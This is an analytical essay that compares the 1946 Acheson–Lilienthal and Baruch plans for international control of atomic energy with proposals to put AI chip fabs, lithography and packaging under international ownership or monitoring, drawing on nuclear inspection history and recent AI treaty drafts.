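# The Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans as a model for international ownership of AI chip fabs

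## The 1946 plans and how AI chips are made

In 1946, the year after it dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States proposed that an international body own or manage every mine, refinery, reactor and processing plant that could yield material for such bombs. The Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan were two versions of this proposal. The Soviet Union refused, and no worldwide body has held such powers since. The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because the chips used to train the most capable AI systems also come from a small number of very large plants, called fabs.

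### Two routes to a bomb

The nuclei of a few very heavy elements split when a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, strikes them. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. A fissile material ("fissionable" in the texts of 1946) can sustain an explosive chain reaction. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, by the government advisers Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), explained that uranium is the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction. Thorium, a somewhat more abundant metal, cannot do so alone, but a state that already had a fair amount of uranium could use thorium to make more explosive material.

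Uranium comes in two main forms, or isotopes. Both have 92 protons, but uranium-238 has three more neutrons than uranium-235. Only uranium-235 can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and it makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. The first route to a bomb was therefore enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the engineers of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, had to use the small difference in weight to separate them.

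One of their methods was gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push a gaseous compound of uranium against a porous barrier that lighter molecules pass through slightly more readily. Molecules containing uranium-235 weigh 349 units and those containing uranium-238 weigh 352, so a single pass can multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most the square root of 352/349, or about 1.0043. Raising the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 per cent to the 90 per cent that suits a bomb requires that ratio to grow more than 1,200-fold, which takes over 1,600 successive passes even with perfect barriers.

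This is why the plant was so big. The K-25 building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, measured half a mile by 1,000 feet, according to the US Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building*. It cost $500 million, employed 12,000 workers and used enormous amounts of electricity, and its operators measured the final product in grams. Even so, two other separation processes contributed uranium to the Hiroshima bomb. Today most enrichment plants use centrifuges, which spin the gas at high speed and need far less power. As early as 1940, six years before the plans, scientists thought centrifuges were one of the two most promising ways to separate uranium-235 on a large scale, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*.

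The second route used plutonium, an element that hardly exists in nature. In a nuclear reactor (then called a "pile"), uranium-235 undergoes a controlled chain reaction, and uranium-238 nuclei absorb some of the neutrons. The resulting uranium-239 decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239, which is fissile. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can separate them without the long cascade of barriers. But making one pound of plutonium takes about 4,000 pounds of uranium, according to the National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium*, and the uranium comes out of the reactor so radioactive that workers have to process it behind heavy shielding.

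At Hanford, in Washington State, the Army and the chemical company DuPont built three reactors to make plutonium. Each was a 1,200-ton block of graphite with 2,004 aluminium tubes that held 200 tons of uranium. Pumps drove 30,000 gallons of river water a minute through the tubes, nearly as much as a city of a third of a million people used, according to the Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations*. The separation buildings were 800 feet long. The site covered 400,000 acres, and the construction camp housed about 50,000 people at its peak in July 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Hanford Engineer Works*. Anyone who wanted a bomb in 1946, whether made from enriched uranium or plutonium, needed uranium ore and industrial works on something like this scale.

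### From the Agreed Declaration to Baruch's speech

On 15 November 1945 President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued what became known as the Agreed Declaration (Truman Library 1945). They acknowledged that atomic weapons brought destruction on an unprecedented scale, that no adequate defence existed and that no single nation could keep a monopoly. They asked the new United Nations to set up a commission to propose ways of sharing basic science, confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals and protecting states that complied from those that did not. The three leaders would not yet share industrial know-how, observing that military and industrial uses of atomic energy depended largely on the same methods and processes. AI chips raise the same difficulty, since a chip that can train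 a model for drug discovery can also train one for cyberattacks.

The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers endorsed the commission in Moscow that December. The Soviet side added the condition that the commission would answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, on questions of security. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats this condition as more than procedural. The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946.

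The American government now needed something to propose there. On 7 January Secretary of State James Byrnes had appointed a committee of five, chaired by his under secretary, Dean Acheson. The other members were General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the Manhattan Project; Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of the country's wartime science; and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. The committee delegated the detailed work to a five-member Board of Consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that built dams and sold electricity, chaired the board. Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas was technical director of the chemical company Monsanto, and Harry Winne was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. The fifth member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the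 physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs.

Four of the board's five members had made their careers in large technical enterprises, which may help explain why they designed an enterprise rather than a police force. By their own account, they had expected to list several alternatives, with the strengths and limits of each, and to recommend none. But after seven weeks of doing little but visiting the plants, questioning the specialists and arguing, they agreed on a single plan. The Department of Energy's history credits Oppenheimer with the plan's central idea. The board signed its report, known ever since as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, on 16 March 1946, and Acheson's committee sent it to Byrnes the next day with a warm endorsement. Byrnes published it as a basis for discussion and expressly not as a statement of policy.

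Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a seventy-five-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present an American plan at the United Nations. Baruch disliked being tied to the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which was already public, but after some months of argument he adopted most of it. He presented his plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. It kept the report's international authority and added punishments for violators that no veto could block. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto and abstained when the commission voted on the plan on 31 December 1946. The Department of Energy judges that by early 1947 the plan had no chance of being adopted.

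### What the board proposed

The board concluded that inspectors alone could never police plants under national control. It proposed a new international body, the Atomic Development Authority, which would run the dangerous parts of atomic energy itself and license states and companies to run the safe parts. The board (Barnard and colleagues) called an activity intrinsically dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, whatever its operator intended. These problems were obtaining the raw material, producing fissile material of sufficient quality and quantity, and turning that material into a weapon. The Authority would therefore have a monopoly on uranium mining, even though a mine is no threat by itself, and on enrichment, running reactors that make plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Hospitals and laboratories could use radioactive tracers freely, and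 states could build small research reactors and, in time, certain power reactors, with fuel leased from the Authority. The board expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to shift as the technology changed, so the Authority would have to keep re-examining it and do its own research for that purpose.

Under this monopoly, only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium or build a plutonium reactor. Anyone else doing so would be a danger signal, showing that a state was breaking out of the agreement even without proof of motive. Leased fuel would be denatured, which means mixed with another isotope so that it still yields power but is harder to use in a bomb. Plants and stockpiles would be spread across many countries in a strategic balance, so that no state could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil. The Authority would take over in stages, starting with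 raw materials, then production plants and finally the work on explosives, and the United States would disclose what it knew in step with this. The board left open when the country would stop making bombs. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said that manufacture would stop once a system of control, with penalties, was working.

### From a chip design to a server

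A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches, and the wires that connect them. A large modern chip has tens of billions of transistors. An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a large set of examples, and nearly all of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator does far more of these multiplications at once than an ordinary processor.

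Production starts when engineers at a firm such as Nvidia describe the circuit's behaviour in a specialised programming language. Design software turns the description into a geometric plan of every transistor and wire, layer by layer. At this point the designers can add a hardware-enabled control, a mechanism in the chip that reports or limits where or how it is used. Most firms that design accelerators have no factory, so they send the plan to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The best-known foundry is the Taiwanese firm TSMC. Specialists then produce a set of masks, flat plates that each carry the pattern of one layer.

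The foundry's factory, called a fab, makes chips on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across, in halls with almost no dust in the air. A leading-edge fab uses the most advanced processes in volume production at the time, so the term refers to different machinery every few years. Companies give these processes names such as "three-nanometre" or "two-nanometre", but the names long ago stopped matching the length of anything on the chip.

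Lithography is the printing step. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a scanner projects a reduced image of a mask's pattern onto it, one small field at a time. A chemical bath then dissolves part of the film and leaves a stencil. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines. For the finest layers, leading-edge fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres in the previous generation of scanners. To make this light, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a glowing plasma. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by extremely smooth mirrors. Only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines.

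After the stencil is printed, other machines etch away the material it leaves bare, deposit a new layer a few atoms thick, or shoot charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. Machines then polish the surface flat for the next round of printing. The fab repeats this for dozens of layers, transistors first and wiring on top, and a wafer spends several months passing through a thousand or more steps. A slight fault in any step can ruin the result. The share of chips that work, called the yield, depends on measurement and patient adjustment by people who know the process well, so a fab with all the right machines can still have a poor yield. At the end, a saw cuts the wafer into rectangles of silicon called dies. Only several dozen of the largest accelerator dies fit on a wafer.

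An accelerator's processor die can calculate far faster than ordinary memory chips can supply it with data, so it needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of eight, twelve or more memory dies with thousands of tiny vertical wires running through them. Different companies make this memory, in different fabs and with different processes. In advanced packaging, a factory then sets one or more processor dies and several memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring, and joins them into one working AI accelerator. Packaging used to be cheap and simple, but for accelerators it has become precise work that few plants do in volume. A shortage of packaging capacity or memory can hold up finished accelerators even when processor dies are plentiful.

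The last step is server assembly. Electronics manufacturers mount the accelerators on circuit boards, along with ordinary processors, network equipment, power supplies and cooling, and fit the boards into racks. A data centre operator then connects the racks so that they act as one machine. The largest of these machines contain more than a hundred thousand accelerators.

### Chips as the point of control

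AI accelerators are physical objects that someone can count and withhold, unlike the data, algorithms and finished models that developers also need, which people can copy and send anywhere. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, lists advanced processors among the requirements for training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), and describes the supply of these chips and of the equipment for making them as geographically concentrated. He also notes that smaller models, cheaper computation and models that anyone may download have lowered the barriers to entry, though in his view they have not ended the dependence on advanced chips.

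Oppenheimer reasoned similarly about uranium. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein's explanation that without uranium, no amount of knowledge would produce a bomb. The analogy is clearly weaker for fabs, because bombs depend on uranium as a matter of nuclear physics, and the board could be confident that no state would find a way around that, whereas AI chips depend on a few fabs because of the current state of the industry, which can change. Ownership also differs. In 1946 the American government owned the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and could have handed them over on its own, while the leading-edge fabs belong to private companies with shareholders in many countries.

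Researchers have turned to the 1946 plans for guidance on AI. Summerscales cites a 2021 paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute on the lessons of the Baruch Plan for powerful technologies. He also reports that Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, wonders whether AI has now reached its own September 1945. Fewer have taken up the boldest part of the plans, international ownership. Under the draft AI treaties published so far, an international body would monitor chip production but leave the fabs with their present owners. A chip authority, which would own or operate a stage of AI chip production as the Atomic Development Authority would have owned and operated reactors, exists only on paper. Could such a body own the fabs, and would that be more workable than what the United States proposed for atomic plants in 1946?

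## Why the 1946 report chose ownership over inspection

The Board of Consultants began by trying to make inspection work. The most familiar proposal in early 1946 was a treaty under which states would keep their own atomic plants, promise not to build bombs and let international inspectors check that they complied. The board unanimously rejected this proposal. Its case for ownership rests on three premises. The first is that peaceful and military atomic work share most of their steps. The second is that rivalry between states defeats inspection. The third is that if only an international body may run dangerous plants, the existence of any other such plant is itself a warning.

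### Shared work

A reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs. A treaty that banned only bombs would therefore leave every state with most of what it needed to make them. Each state would have little to rely on except the others' word, and Barnard and colleagues thought fear of a surprise attack would soon destroy that trust. A state that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong motive to start a secret bomb programme, even if the neighbour was honest.

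Peaceful and military uses overlap for longer with AI chips than with atomic materials. Atomic work became distinctly military when someone shaped fissile material into a weapon, but the uses of chips diverge only in the data centre. The owner of the fabs would know how many accelerators existed and who had received them, but not what anyone was doing with them. The overlap is a good reason to control AI chips, but a weaker reason to own the fabs in particular.

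### The board's objections to inspectors

A technical committee on inspection, set up by the Manhattan Project, advised the board that every stage from the mine to the bomb needed some control, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough alone. Inspectors would have to understand each plant as well as its operators did, even as methods changed quickly. They could hardly search for a secret factory that used a process they didn't know about.

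The human difficulties worried the board even more. It cited an estimate that guarding one gaseous diffusion plant against theft of material would take 300 inspectors, which at K-25 would have been about one for every forty workers. Inspectors would have to check people of every rank, as well as accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The board expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. Local officials might threaten or bribe inspectors, or be accused of it, and each incident would become a quarrel between governments.

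The board also did not believe that able people would want to be inspectors. It wrote that inspectors whose only job was to look for bad faith would have a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". It compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition in the United States, and contrasted them with the talented young people then joining the growing airline industry. An authority that designed reactors and prospected for ore could offer careers with a future, as the airlines did.

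Rivalry between states underlay these problems. Rich uranium deposits occurred in fewer places than oil, and the board expected states to compete for them more fiercely. As long as each state ran its own plants, it would want them to be bigger and better than its neighbour's, and inspectors would work against the interests of every government that received them. The board argued that if an international body ran the plants, no state would have a lawful stake in this competition.

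The board still wanted some inspection. The Authority's geologists would survey the world for uranium, and its engineers would visit reactors that used its leased fuel, both to advise and to inspect. If the Authority suspected a secret plant in a place it had no right to enter, it could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the state for access. Because the Authority would design its own plants, it could make them easy to audit. It might leave a uranium deposit unmined, or reject an enrichment method, if theft would be too hard to detect.

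### Inspection in practice

Governments eventually adopted something close to the scheme the board had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, inspects plants that states and companies own. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept the agency's inspections. This record can be used to test the claim that rivalry makes inspection fail.

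The estimate of 300 inspectors per plant now looks too high. The IAEA has a few hundred inspectors for the entire world, because instruments do much of the monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws on this system for precedents. It cites more than 700 declared facilities that the agency monitors, over 1,400 cameras, and more than 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or moved equipment.

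Iraq offers the strongest support for the board's view. During the 1980s inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year, checked the material that Iraq had declared and reported nothing wrong. Meanwhile Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings on the same site and at plants that Iraq had never declared. This work became known after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying away parts of calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with large magnets. The Manhattan Project had used calutrons to make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and Western analysts had largely stopped looking for them because the method was so inefficient. Iraq later admitted that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had also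 planned to extract enriched uranium from reactor fuel under inspection, quickly enough to escape the inspectors' notice.

The inspectors had missed the calutrons partly because their job was to account for declared material, not to search the country. Ownership alone would not have made the hidden buildings easier to find. But the board's wider monopoly might have given an earlier warning, because Iraq was also extracting uranium from its own phosphate ore. The rules of the 1980s allowed this without routine inspection, while the 1946 plan would have made it a violation from the start.

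When inspections began in North Korea in 1992, its government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on one occasion in 1990. Inspectors measured the americium in samples taken from the equipment. Americium builds up in plutonium at a known rate after separation, so its share reveals the plutonium's age. The samples indicated several separations over several years, and therefore probably more plutonium than North Korea had declared. The IAEA asked to see two sites that appeared to hold the waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision for a decade, expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy within months, but other governments failed to stop North Korea from building a bomb, and an international owner would have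 depended on the same governments.

The IAEA's governing board responded to both cases in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can choose to add to their existing inspection agreements. States that accept it must report on uranium mines, research into the fuel cycle and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with a day's notice or less, and take swabs that can reveal microscopic traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but North Korea never accepted it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

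Rival great powers have also accepted inspections by each other. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union provided for thirteen years of inspections. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors were stationed at the gates of a former missile factory around the clock and could weigh and sometimes X-ray the vehicles that left. The treaty collapsed in 2019, long after those inspections had ended, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

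The board's claim that inspection alone offered no prospect of security was too strong. No state is publicly known to have made a bomb from material taken from a declared plant while inspectors were still working there. Inspection has failed at secret plants, and it has ended when a government expelled the inspectors. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons programmes, whereas the board wanted a system that would bind them all. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be closer to the system the board wanted, which is the harder case. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) considers the nuclear experience relevant to AI treaties because both kinds of agreement must protect secrets and restrict companies as well as governments. It also warns that states would probably accept only less costly checks for AI, at least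 until they take the risks more seriously.

### The danger signal

The board's third premise was that international ownership would provide a clear danger signal. Where states may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine still has to establish where the ore is going. If only the Authority could mine uranium, the existence of any other mine would be a "red light". The board thought a prohibited operation would be far easier to discover than the misuse of a lawful one. It also expected a complete secret programme, from mine to bomb, to be too large to hide.

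Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz shows what happens without such a rule. An Iranian opposition group revealed the plant in 2002, before Iran had declared it. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid its members from enriching uranium under inspection, so the discovery started an argument about Iran's intentions that lasted more than two decades. Under the 1946 plan, the plant itself would have been a violation, whatever Iran intended.

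The same rule would be harder to apply to leading-edge fabs. It suited uranium because, as the board observed, uranium had few commercial uses in 1946. Leading-edge fabs use the same machines to make AI accelerators and processors for phones, laptops and ordinary servers, and a foundry can switch products largely by loading different masks. If a treaty outlawed only the unauthorised production of AI chips, building a new fab would still be legal. Its owner would say it was for phones, and inspectors would again have to judge its purpose.

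The board's test for a dangerous plant was whether minor changes in operation could turn it to making material for bombs. A leading-edge fab meets the equivalent test, so a chip authority that followed the board's reasoning would own all such fabs, including those that make phone chips, and anyone else's leading-edge fab would be illegal whatever it made. The board accepted a similar consequence for electricity, expecting the Authority's own plants to produce about half of all atomic power. But there was no atomic power industry to take over in 1946, whereas a chip authority would take over the supply of a product that billions of people already use. The share of its output that went to AI would depend on which stage of production it owned.

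A ban would also need a clear definition, which is harder to write for leading-edge chipmaking than for plutonium because the leading edge moves every few years. Negotiators could define the ban by a particular machine, such as an EUV scanner, but older equipment can also make useful AI chips at a higher cost. They would have to choose between a narrow ban with gaps and a broad one that covered many ordinary factories.

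### What a new plant tells an observer

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes the value of a danger signal easier to see. Suppose an observer believes there is a 5 per cent chance that a certain state is breaking out of an AI agreement, which is the same as odds of 1 to 19. A satellite picture then shows what looks like a new leading-edge fab that nobody has authorised or registered. The rule is:

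new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the plant if the state is breaking out ÷ chance of seeing it if the state is honest)

All the numbers in this example are invented. The first row of the table describes a treaty under which states can build fabs freely and inspectors only later check what the fabs make. In the second row, every leading-edge fab must register and admit inspectors, whoever owns it, and unregistered fabs are illegal. In the third row, a chip authority has a monopoly. The example assumes that a state breaking out would hide its plant more carefully if the plant itself were illegal.

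| Rule | Plant visible if breaking out | Plant visible if honest | Ratio | Probability of breakout after the sighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States build freely, inspectors check use | 60% | 30% | 2 | about 10% |
| Unregistered fabs are illegal | 40% | 1% | 40 | about 68% |
| Only the authority may own fabs | 40% | 0.4% | 100 | about 84% |

Under the first rule, honest states routinely build fabs, so sighting one is only weak evidence of breakout. Under the monopoly, an honest state almost never appears to have such a plant, and does so only when an observer mistakes another factory for one. If such mistakes rose from 0.4 to 4 per cent, the ratio would fall to 10 and the probability of breakout to about 34 per cent. A danger signal is therefore useful only if observers can tell a leading-edge fab from an older one.

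Finding no plant is weaker evidence than finding one. In the monopoly example, a state that is breaking out hides its plant six times in ten, so finding nothing lowers the probability of a breakout only from 5 to about 3 per cent. Iraq's clean record before 1991 was weak evidence for the same reason.

The second row matters most for the choice between ownership and inspection because it shows that the danger signal does not depend on international ownership. Most of the signal comes from making unlisted plants illegal, and a treaty can do that while leaving the listed plants with their present owners. The board combined exclusive rights with ownership because it did not trust inspectors inside national plants. The numbers are invented, so the gap between 68 and 84 per cent is not evidence of the gap's real size.

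### What recent AI treaty designs propose

MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, comes close to the second row. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until someone can show how to build it safely. The coalition would ban the largest training runs and keep nearly all AI chips in declared data centres. Under Article VI, a technical body would monitor every plant that makes or could make AI chips, including the fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory, testing, packaging and assembly. It would track each new chip until it was installed in a declared data centre. Where such tracking was impossible, AI chip production would have to stop.

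Scher and colleagues worry about breakout, the interval in which a state that abandons the agreement could build superintelligence before others stop it. Members could normally sell each other chips, but selling the machines that make chips would require a consensus of the agreement's executive council, because a country might join, build an industry and then leave, and a fab can produce chips for many years while a chip lasts only a few. The council could also limit the number of AI chips made each year. Large data centres and their chips could remain privately owned.

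The notes to Article VI rely on examining the chips themselves to separate AI chips from ordinary ones. An inspector with access to a chip can tell a current AI accelerator from a phone processor by its large high-bandwidth memory and its multiplication circuits. The drafters concede that a chip's outward appearance reveals little about what it can do, and they leave the exact definitions to an annex that nobody has yet written. If monitoring proved infeasible, they would ban all production of new AI chips.

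Three of the same researchers had explored that fallback four months earlier in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). They describe a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips and argue that rival states could verify it independently because advanced fabs are large, expensive and fragile. They rate the technology for confirming that a fab has shut down as ready, but give a medium rating to inspecting working fabs and a low one to verifying that new chips contain the right hardware-enabled controls. Any production would violate the moratorium, so it would provide a danger signal much like the board's. It would require no international owner, but nobody would get new AI chips for any purpose.

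Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six of the eight would track chip production, three would inspect fabs and two would cap output. The comparison has no category for international ownership of fabs. They consider a secret fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex, though this could change if dangerous AI came to need fewer or simpler chips. Even then, they expect hidden data centres to evade inspectors before hidden fabs do. They assess only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems where monitoring and ownership differ most.

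Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, rely more on openness. Their scenario, published as the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, is a recommendation in the form of a story in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the plan, the chip rules would let both governments know where all the chips are, so neither could cheat even if it wanted to. Some critics had called this Orwellian, which recalls the board's fear that inspection would be obnoxious to Americans. The essay's author is not a neutral judge, since he mentioned in *Introducing Plan A* that some of his own writing went into the plan.

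These designs all favor monitoring, but they are not fully independent of one another. Two come from the same team at MIRI, and Koopmanschap and Barten build on that team's work. None includes a comparison of ownership and monitoring like the board's.

### Adding ownership to monitoring

The best reason to add ownership concerns the listed fabs, where the danger signal doesn't help. A company with a monitored fab still wants to sell more chips, and its government still wants a larger industry than its rival's. A yearly cap on output would put the monitors in conflict with both, the kind of conflict the board thought no police force could survive. An international owner could decide for itself to make fewer chips.

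Ownership would also make it easier to check what is inside a chip. To confirm that a chip contains the controls its maker promised, and no hidden way around them, an outsider has to examine microscopic wiring. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers of checks. An authority that held the masks and ran the machines would see much more than a visiting inspector. It could also design its fabs to be easy to audit, as the board wanted for atomic plants. The study suggests, however, that neutral third parties could do the checking while the companies keep their fabs. Scher and colleagues similarly point out that the IAEA already publishes guidance on designing plants to be easy to inspect.

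Ownership, however, does not stop a government from seizing a plant on its own soil. A seizure would be a clear warning, but so was North Korea's expulsion of inspectors. The board also saw an advantage in having the same people develop atomic energy and guard against its misuse, but that arrangement creates a conflict of interest. The United States tried it domestically with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics came to doubt that it could do both honestly, and Congress split it up in 1974. A chip authority funded by accelerator sales would have a reason to make more accelerators, so someone else would have to inspect it.

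Owning the fabs would also do nothing about the chips that have already left them. In 1946 one country held nearly all the fissile material produced so far, and the board could hope to put the rest under control from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Most of the remainder probably belong to smaller firms or to owners in China, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Finding those chips would still take customs records, informants and inspections of data centres.

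## Which stage of chip production an authority would own

A chip authority could choose which stage of production to own by starting from the test that the Board of Consultants applied to atomic plants. The board called an activity dangerous if it solved the problem of obtaining the raw material, producing fissile material or making the weapon. A plant could meet this test "either in the actual fact of its physical installation, or by subtle alterations thereof".

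### The line of 1946

The dangerous list covered prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium, as well as enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. The board considered tracers and small research reactors safe. It also counted power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts as safe if they burned denatured fuel and contained no extra uranium or thorium, but it called this case marginal. A state that wanted bombs from such a reactor would have to shut it down, remove the radioactive waste and denaturant from the fuel, and build a weapons plant. The board guessed that this would take two or three years and yield only a few bombs. The board saw no danger in amounts of material that were small compared with what a bomb needs.

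The board wanted the Authority to begin with the mines. Uranium was indispensable, rich deposits formed only under special geological conditions, and the metal had few commercial uses. Complete control of uranium would therefore have solved the raw-material problem by itself, and the board added thorium only in case some uranium escaped control. The Authority would also own the refineries and stockpiles, and would sell by-products such as radium and vanadium through ordinary commercial channels. The board hoped that controlling the ore early would reduce the need for more burdensome kinds of inspection later.

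The Acheson–Lilienthal report extended the Authority's control beyond the mines, on the grounds that no single point of control was reliable enough to be the only safeguard. It described the production plants as perhaps the most dangerous activity of all, since they made the material that could explode. It also gave the Authority research on explosives, because an agency that did not know the newest ways to make a bomb could not tell which activities were still safe.

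### Silicon is not uranium

The board admitted that its task would have been vastly harder if atomic energy could come from "clay or iron or some other common material". AI chips are close to that case, because silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust by weight and is a main component of clay. Chipmakers need extremely pure silicon, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July survey of supply-chain chokepoints, reports that five firms supply 90 per cent of wafers. But wafers go into nearly every kind of chip, including those in cars and washing machines, so an authority that owned the wafer makers would control the whole electronics industry to reach the small part that makes AI chips.

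A chip authority would have to own a machine, a plant or a skill instead of a mineral. Others could reinvent a machine more easily than they could replace ore, and machines already sold would keep working. Each bomb uses up uranium, so whoever holds the ore limits the number of future bombs. But a lithography scanner sold today can print wafers for many years, even if an authority later takes over its manufacturer. The choice of stage therefore depends a good deal on how soon owning it would affect the supply of accelerators.

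Applied literally, the board's test would cover almost every stage of chip production. Lithography machines help solve the problem of getting the means of production, and logic fabs, memory fabs and packaging plants help solve the problem of making accelerators in suitable quality and quantity. The board's reasons for starting with uranium offer a way to rank these stages, which the test does not. By those reasons, a good candidate would be hard to do without, come from few suppliers and have few other uses.

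The table below compares six candidates for ownership. The shares come from *Artificial Intelligence* and Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which estimates how many components the four largest American accelerator designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used in 2024 and 2025. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimates of the time between each production step and the sale of the finished chip, and ignores inventories.

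| Stage | Main suppliers | Largest share | Share of output used for AI accelerators | Delay before sales of new accelerators stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | No estimate; the machines also print phone, PC and memory chips | Years, while installed machines keep running |
| Leading-edge logic | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC, about 90% | About 10% in 2025 | 8–14 weeks after the last wafer is finished |
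| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix, about 57% | About 90% in 2025 | 8–16 weeks |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 90% | About 87% in 2025 | 6–10 weeks |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Amazon | Nvidia, about 86% of accelerators | Most of Nvidia's business | Years, while foundries print existing designs |
| Finished accelerators | The same design firms | As for design | All | At once |

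### Lithography machines and logic fabs

Of the stages of chip production, EUV lithography looks most like uranium mining. It comes early in the chain, every leading-edge fab depends on it, and only ASML sells the machines. Owning ASML would give an authority a powerful way to stop new rival fabs, but it would do little about existing ones unless the authority also withheld the spare parts and servicing that their scanners need. Withholding these would affect accelerators sooner than blocking new fabs would, but it would disrupt phone and laptop chips as much as accelerators. It could also disrupt memory production, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) mentions reports that customers have offered to pay for EUV machines for the memory maker SK Hynix.

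When people talk about controlling AI chips, most have leading-edge logic fabs in mind. TSMC's share of about 90 per cent is uncertain because the analysts' figure it is based on may include an older generation of chips, so Epoch AI uses a range of 85 to 95 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence* also gives a figure of 92 per cent for Taiwan, but this is based on the fabs' location rather than their ownership and relies on a 2021 source. Such a fab is very hard to replace. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) says that one costs tens of billions of dollars and that its owner needs specialised, hard-to-copy know-how to get enough working chips from each wafer.

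The drawback is that an authority that bought the logic fabs in 2025 to control AI would have mainly supplied phone and computer companies. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into smartphones, PCs, networking equipment and other products. Apple alone probably used more of TSMC's three-nanometre wafers than all four designers used for their accelerators.

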